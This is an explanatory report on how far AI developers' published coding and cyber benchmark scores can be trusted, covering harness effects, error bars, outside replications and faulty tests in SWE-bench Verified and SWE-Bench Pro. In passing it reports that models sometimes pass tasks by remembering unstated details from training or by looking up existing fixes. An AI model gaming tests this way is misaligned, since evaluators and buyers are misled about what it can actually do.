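# Whether AI developers' reported coding and cyber scores can be trusted, and what it takes to check them

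## What a reported score claims and what has to be true for the claim to hold

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large language models publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, in a launch post and in a system card (the document in which a developer reports its capability and safety tests). Coding benchmarks measure whether a model can repair or extend real software. Cyber benchmarks measure whether it can find security flaws and use them to break into systems. Buyers use these scores to compare products, and journalists use them to rank companies. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission expect benchmarks to be fundamental in deciding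 which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

A developer that reports 80% on a coding benchmark is claiming that a grader (usually a program) marked four in five attempts as passes. The further claim that the model can do this kind of work rests on assumptions that are not visible in the score.

### How a SWE-bench task works

Many of the best-known coding scores come from *SWE-bench* and benchmarks based on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected changes that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that also altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the old code with and without the programmer's fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least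 one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the whole repository as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if all the tests that failed before now pass and all the tests of the software's other functions (a median of 51 per task) still pass. No human reads the code. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

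SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built at Scale AI, a data company. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in the original. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale AI holds back the remaining 858 for later checks. Grading works the same way, but people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. If the tests depend on a particular function name, the task provides it, because they would otherwise fail a correct patch that used a different name.

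### One score from run to headline

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. To produce a score like this, a developer first needs a harness, the software around the model that sets its prompt, tools, and limits on time and turns. Deng and colleagues used a public harness, SWE-agent, with the same prompt for all models and at most 50 turns. Anthropic used its own harness, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a small technology site.

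The developer also chooses how many attempts to make and how to count them. Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card gives the settings as maximum reasoning effort and an average over five trials. Counting differently can change a score a good deal. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, gives scores on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, of 88.0% for a single attempt and 99.2% for success within four attempts.

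An 80% score on 731 tasks is about 585 passes per trial, but it isn't always clear which model produced them. When Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark.

Anthropic then puts the average in a table beside rival models' scores, which it took from the rivals' own documents without re-running the tests. The press builds further tables from these. R&D World (2026) combined figures from Anthropic and OpenAI documents into one table, with Fable 5 at 80.0%, Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Tech Jacks Solutions gives Fable 5 80.3%, which R&D World's table lists as the score of its sibling Mythos 5. That small error matters less than putting scores from different harnesses and effort settings in one row, which makes them look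 as if a single tester produced them.

### The main forms of cyber test

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a string of text (the flag) in a deliberately insecure program or server, and the model passes if it breaks in and returns the string. In an exploit benchmark, the model is given software with a known vulnerability and must write working attack code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two benchmarks of this kind. In a simulated network, the model starts at an entry point in a set of connected machines, built to resemble an organization's, and must reach a target such as a database. Testers count either how often it reaches the target or how many steps it completes on the way. As in coding, the harness, the number of attempts and the grader all affect the score.

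### Six premises between the score and the capability

A reader who goes from "the developer reports 80%" to "the model can do this work" relies on all of the following:

1. An outsider who ran the test would get the same number.
2. The developer measured rival models in the same way as its own.
3. A pass means that the model solved the task.
4. The model worked the answer out, and did not remember it or look it up.
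5. The tasks stand for the ability that the developer claims.
6. The published results are representative of the results that the developer has.

These conditions can fail separately. On reproducibility, even a benchmark's owner can publish two different scores for one model. Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 23.3% on the public tasks, while the paper by Deng and colleagues lists it at 41.8% on the same 731 tasks, with a harness of the same name. The paper's figure is for GPT-5 at high effort, but effort is probably not the main cause of the gap, since the scores on the start-up tasks were 15.7% at high effort and 14.9% at medium.

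A score can be reproducible and still be part of an unfair comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step. The rivals' scores in the same chart came from runs without such a prompt. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% on equal terms. Unequal comparisons remain common, and it is not always clear which model they favor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, in which OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

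A grader can accept a wrong solution (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). Auditors have found faults in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Repeating the run does not expose these faults, because a faulty test produces the same result for everyone who runs it.

A model can also answer correctly by copying an answer it saw during training (contamination) or found during the test (answer retrieval). OpenAI acknowledged a concern of this kind about old software vulnerabilities and built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drops can't be attributed to memorization alone.

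Whether the tasks stand for the claimed ability depends on the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which it cannot (intelligence). It recommends asking what the developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. The share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that a model passes is a criterion. "Can do a software engineer's job" is much closer to a construct, and the test omits parts of that job. Deng and colleagues note that their setup measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification, but not how well it resolves ambiguity. They also report that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. A score on public code also does not carry over to private code. GPT-5 scored lower on the start-up tasks,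 by about 8 points according to the web page and about 26 according to the paper.

The scores a developer reports may not be representative. Chan found that the GPT-4o launch post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 shortly before. In the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI says that its scores are the highest the model achieved at any effort setting, so a customer who runs it at a cheaper setting should expect lower performance.

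All of these failures can happen without anyone lying. Chan's view in 2024 was that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. If that still holds, an honest developer that reports 80% did get 80% in its own run. The first premise also requires that somebody else's harness give 80%, and the developer's honesty doesn't guarantee that. An honest developer can also cite a rival's outdated score, use a test that accepts wrong code, or publish selectively, even if every sentence it publishes is true.

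### How far chance alone can move a score

An outsider will rarely get exactly 80.0%, so it helps to know how large a difference chance can produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error is then, roughly, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate on the whole pool:

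SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the pass rate as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For 80% on 731 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 731 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0148, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 77% to 83%. For 41.5% on 23 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points and the interval runs from about 21% to 62%, so the model could be weak or fairly strong.

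The formula needs two adjustments, which have opposite effects. Making several attempts at each task reduces the error somewhat. In Miller's worked example, five attempts cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by about half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of tasks still matters. Related tasks increase the error because they provide less information than independent ones. The 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and Scale Labs reports that every model scores below 10% on some repositories, while certain models exceed 50% on others. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times larger on three reading and mathematics benchmarks. If it were three times larger here, the 1.5 points for Fable 5 would become more than 4.

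The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points, nearly five times the gap's standard error of 2.3 points, so by this simple formula chance is a poor explanation for the lead. Its 2.2-point lead over Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is about one standard error and could easily be noise. Miller recommends comparing the two models task by task, which is more precise, but this requires per-task results, and a launch table has only the averages.

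Few developers publish any of this. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, criticizes the habit of reporting scores without error bars and notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Mercor, the company that owns the APEX-SWE coding benchmark, is an exception. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 65.5% ± 6.2%. That margin covers only chance. Using ten times as many tasks would shrink it by a factor of about three, but would not correct for a faulty grader or for answers the model had memorized.

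### Who does the checking, and how soon

The developer sees the most, including the runs it chose not to publish, but also has the most to gain from a high score. A benchmark's owner, such as Scale AI or Mercor, knows the grader well and can keep tasks secret, but has an interest in the benchmark's reputation. A contractor whom the developer pays may get generous access, but the developer may decide what the public hears. An independent evaluator is free to publish what it finds. Vals AI, which publishes *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, fits this description because it runs all its own evaluations, but it also writes many of its benchmarks, so it is an owner as well. The last kind of evaluator is a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose cyber capability tests Anthropic lists in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These groups need different degrees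 of access and do not all test the same things. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* names the institute and METR, a non-profit evaluator, among those who tested Fable 5.2 before release, but does not connect them with the coding scores it relays.

Most published scores come from the developers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles results for 34 models from 10 companies and describes them as predominantly self-reported, with independent verification following "by weeks to months". It gives no data on the delay, but some outside results arrive much faster. Mercor tested Fable 5 before its launch. Vals AI posted results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, the day Google announced it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported an independent index score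 for Fable 5.2 in the week of its release.

Outside evaluators may check a model's score on one benchmark soon after launch but not its score on another. A day after Fable 5's launch, Tech Jacks Solutions could cite a Vals AI result for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-Bench Pro, it had only Anthropic's own figure, and an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI was still pending.

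## Whether outside runs reproduce the developers' numbers, and how the test setup changes them

The best evidence for trusting developers' scores comes from GPQA Diamond, a short science test with 198 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, tested eight models on it, one per developer, and checked whether chance could explain the gap between each model's published score and its score in Epoch's runs.

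| Model | Published score (%) | Outside score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
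| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separated the two scores. Researchers usually call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and the lowest here is 0.32. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no evidence of majority voting, in which a tester asks each question many times and counts only the most common answer.

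This test could detect only large exaggerations. Epoch divided each gap by the standard error and looked for a ratio above 1.96. That requires a gap of 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1, so a developer that had added three points to its score would have passed. The threshold was also higher than necessary. The formula in the previous section gives a standard error of 3.1 points for a score of 73.2% on 198 questions, almost exactly Epoch's figure for Opus 4.1. Most of that error comes from which questions happen to be in the set. Epoch and the developers used the same set, so comparing their results question by question could have detected smaller gaps.

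For one of the eight scores, Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for Mistral Large. Six of the other seven scores are higher than Epoch's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be above it about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high. Developers may also get higher scores because they know better settings for their own models than an outsider does.

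Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in a developer's favor. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version of the model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. It isn't clear whether the GPQA score was affected, but if it was, Epoch's test didn't detect it.

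Epoch's comparison is good evidence that developers don't add ten points to their scores on a simple test, but weak evidence about whether they add two or three. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Epoch warns that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks.

### Larger gaps on coding benchmarks

The gaps are larger on coding. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated in September 2026, lists 88 results, 84 of them from the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, has copied a list of developers' own scores from the aggregator llm-stats. Vals AI also lists scores for thirteen of the top fifteen models on that list. The developer's score is higher for ten of these models, equal for two and lower for one, with an average gap of 3.8 points. The gap is 4.2 points for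 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.6 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 11.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max. For GPT-5, an older model, PC Gamer quotes 74.9% from OpenAI's launch chart, while Vals AI measured 69.0%.

The average is only a rough guide, partly because picking from the top of a list favors models whose published scores came out high. The two exact matches, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, are also a little suspicious, since repeated runs of one model rarely agree to a tenth of a point. Morph notes that the aggregator used a third party's score for at least one model on another benchmark, so it may have done the same here.

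Chance is unlikely to explain the Qwen gap. LayerLens, an evaluation company, reports in *What a benchmark score actually measures* that it ran Qwen3.7 Max twice on mini-SWE-agent in June 2026 and got 70.6% and 72.8%. Vals AI got 68.8% on the same harness. These three outside scores span 4 points, and the developer's 80.4% is 7.6 points above the highest.

The developer could have exaggerated its score or used a harness that suits the model better. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three versions of GPT-5.4 on both Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The results help separate these two explanations for OpenAI's models. The table also includes scores from Scale AI's leaderboard, as Morph copied them in September 2026. All figures are percentages of the 731 public tasks.

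| Model | Developer's score | Terminus-2 | Codex | Scale's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4 | – | – | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | – | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | – | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | – | – | 46.1 |

GPT-5.4 nano scored 15 points below OpenAI's figure on Terminus-2, but came within 0.3 points of it on Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The other two models came within 4 points on Codex. So an outsider using OpenAI's harness could roughly reproduce OpenAI's numbers. CAIS had also blocked ways for a model to look up the existing fix, which may account for some of the remaining difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, CAIS got a score 3.3 points higher than Anthropic's own, which is evidence against developers always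 inflating their scores.

Scale's leaderboard also has one gap of about 15 points, between the 56.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Codex and the 41.0% Scale measured. For GPT-5.4, Scale's score is slightly higher than OpenAI's. Test conditions differ between rows, according to footnotes copied by Morph, although Morph calls the leaderboard standardized. Scale ran GPT-5.4 on mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.6 on an older harness. It also allowed some models 50 turns and the rest 250.

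These differences are large enough to change which company's model scores higher. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own numbers and by 7.2 points on Scale's leaderboard. But GPT-5.4 trails by 6.2 points on Terminus-2, the only column in which both models ran on the same harness.

### Why the harness matters more for agents

The harness has little to do on GPQA, because the tester sends a question with four options and the model replies with a letter. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with several prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the model's word choices are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but that difference is not significant on 198 questions, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

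A coding agent opens a file, edits a few lines, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, often for dozens of turns. The harness affects every turn, including how much of its earlier work stays in the model's input, and small differences can add up. If a task takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 74% of such tasks, but one that does so 98% of the time will finish only 55%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the effect is weaker in practice, but an awkward editing tool can still lower a model's score by many points.

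Epoch found that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark's setup, especially for weaker models. CAIS's results show a similar pattern. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for the mini version and 15 for nano. This reduced the full model's lead over nano from 13 points to less than 3, so the choice of harness could change whether a buyer considers the cheaper model good enough.

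Turn limits also affect scores, including in cyber tests. In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% on the newer version of ExploitBench is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% run used a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol.

A developer's own harness can give a higher or lower score than an outside one. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI found the reverse on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The runs in Codex and Claude Code were much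 shorter. Codex took under two minutes per task, compared with seven for mini-SWE-agent, so GPT-5.5 may have done worse in Codex because it worked less. Shorter runs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 scored only 76.2% in a third product, Factory, which took nearly seven minutes per task.

Sometimes the harness hardly changes the score. Morph describes a test in which a team at the research institute imec ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in three harnesses. The model solved 33, 32 and 32 of them, although one harness cost half as much to run as the others.

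An evaluator has to choose what to measure. Epoch recommends a shared, simple harness for comparing models, and the leading commercial agents for finding out what the best systems can do. A simple harness can disadvantage a model trained to use other tools. Adapting the harness to each model avoids this problem, but makes comparisons harder and tempts the evaluator to tune the setup until the score rises.

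The lower of two scores is not necessarily the more accurate one, because an outsider may put less effort than the developer into elicitation (getting the model's best performance). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after the group overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Part of the gap between Epoch's earlier scores and the developers' therefore came from Epoch's own setup, and it would have been wrong to blame the developers for all of it.

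### Hosting companies and dropped tasks

The service a tester uses to access a model can also change its score. This is mainly a problem for open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download them. Epoch ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to the account of Epoch's chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

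Most of the causes Epoch lists are technical failures. Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss, one host did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so all three effort levels performed the same. GLM-4.6 did well on Fireworks when Epoch called it directly, but Fireworks returned errors and empty answers when requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many hosts.

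Epoch tried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. It doesn't do this for its regular published scores, so a careful evaluator would see smaller differences than these, but would still need time to find and fix the errors. Epoch also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. This makes outside scores for a new open model less reliable early on, when people most want them.

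The programming interface also affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second language model plays the user.

Evaluators often look for the right settings by experimenting until they can replicate a known score. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it makes agreement with the developer less informative, because an evaluator who stops adjusting once the results match has partly produced the match. Epoch describes this as a general practice and does not say whether it affected the eight GPQA results.

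Dropped tasks matter much less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and some evaluators leave out those that don't run reliably on their machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, Epoch uses 484, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later releases. Epoch calculated that its 16 omissions would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 passed 74.9% of 477 tasks, or about 357. If it had failed all 23 dropped tasks, it would have scored 71.5% on all 500, still above the 69.0% that Vals AI measured. The dropped tasks could therefore explain at most 3.4 points of the 5.9-point gap, and probably far less.

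### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day of the launch. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 2D puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This isn't a coding test, but the settings that differed are ones that OpenAI also uses in Codex. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

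| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from earlier moves. On the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it saves. OpenAI examined ARC Prize's official harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarizes a long history, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of deleting the oldest messages.

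Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that a test without them measures a setup few customers use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because a single minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison between developers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those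 conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because it accepts that a model's performance with its provider's own features is a separate question.

OpenAI sells both the model and the assembled system that scored 99.9%, and TNW acknowledges that any developer can switch on the same features. That weakens the objection in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a system earned the score while OpenAI sells a model. For a customer who uses Astra in Codex, or with the settings OpenAI recommends, 99.9% is probably the better guide to how it would do on games like these. A customer whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect something closer to 62.7%.

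Models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same harness, and those in OpenAI's launch table did not. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run on OpenAI's harness, but not that the other models had run on a different one. TNW had also published the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the difference in harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by about 32 points, which is less than half the 70-point gap in the table but still a very large lead. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness on which Opus 5 cleared every level, so Astra is not the only model that can score near 100% on a favorable harness.

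### What "state of the art" rests on

In the same launch post, OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads in three of the six coding rows in the post's table. One of the three is an internal test of database migration, which outsiders can't check. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, and on DeepSWE it leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3. It trails Claude Fable 5 by less than half a point on both versions of FrontierCode. On the Coding Agent Index, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs, it trails Claude Opus 5 by 1.1 points. OpenAI gave no figure for Fable 5.1 on that index, but TNW reports a score of 70, three points ahead of Astra.

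Astra's leads are all 2.1 points or less, except on the internal test, and changing the harness can easily move a coding score by more than that. The table supports the claim that Astra is among the best coding models, but not that it is the best.

The scores within such a table often come from different testers. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards and doesn't run those models itself. The footnotes in the Astra post describe other arrangements. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, while the benchmark's creators produced the Claude scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it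 took the instruction from a similar message in Codex and did not optimize it for the benchmark.

The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, while a copied score may come from a single setting. Taking the maximum helps even if every setting is equally good, because scores vary by chance. With six such settings, the best run will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above a typical one. The two LayerLens runs of Qwen3.7 Max suggest a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would make the advantage about 2 points, as large as Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI may have chosen the higher of two results for ARC-AGI-3. According to Forlini, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure of 99.9% matches the result at high effort.

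Allowing several attempts can raise a score much more. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so Sol must have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks. OpenAI put only the single-attempt scores in its table, which are the right ones for a user who has no grader to tell which of four different answers is correct.

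Reported scores can change after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra post from launch day with the version online a day later. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6% while Fable 5.1's went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead grew from about 10 points to 20, then shrank to 15. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Fable 5.1's initial drop of nearly 10 points is larger than that.

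The experts Forlini consulted disagreed about what the changes meant. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions, which helps its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, was not surprised by late changes, because the model and its settings are usually still shifting in the last days before a launch. Some of the revisions also raised Anthropic's scores, which is evidence against a deliberate effort to make Astra look better. Chen wants companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score. Without that information, an outsider can't tell which of three figures for Fable 5.1 to try to reproduce.

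Copied comparison scores are common among other developers too. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, chosen at random from the 64 eligible reports linked in a widely used software library. Developers reran every comparison model under one setup for only eight of the reports. One was the Mistral 7B report, for which the developers used their own evaluation software. Twenty-two reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

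These counts are approximate. Two language models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on was real, but no human has checked how they classified the reports. The sample also leaves out closed models such as Astra and Claude, and most of the reports are fairly old. Türkoğlu's table of results suggests some improvement: developers reran the tests on rival models in four of the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026, compared with four of the 28 earlier ones. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

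## Whether a passed coding test means a solved task

Even a reproducible score counts only the patches that passed the tests. The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro wanted to confirm that their own fixes worked, and had no reason to make sure the tests accepted every other correct fix or rejected every wrong one.

Some tests require a detail that isn't in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551, a task from a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make the tool's diagrams show type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer put part of the fix in a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem without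 a function of that name fails with an import error.

Other tests check things the task description doesn't mention. In sympy-18199, a task from a Python mathematics library, the original programmer fixed three issues with one function in a single change. The description covers only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

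Sometimes the task and the tests contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

All of these faults produce false fails, but tests that check too little produce false passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new cache, a store of recently used data. The tests cover only the error cases, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

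### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks like these. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of those 500 tasks contained errors.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests a higher figure. It covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the task description left out, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

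The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had failed, and a faulty test is one reason a model fails. But 16% is probably too low, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Tests that are too weak are especially likely to be in that unaudited group, because they would have helped o3 pass and so kept the task out of the audit.

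Models can pass some faulty tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, yet Vals AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. At that score, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. A model can pass some of these tasks by guessing an unstated detail, and OpenAI found signs that some models remember such details from training.

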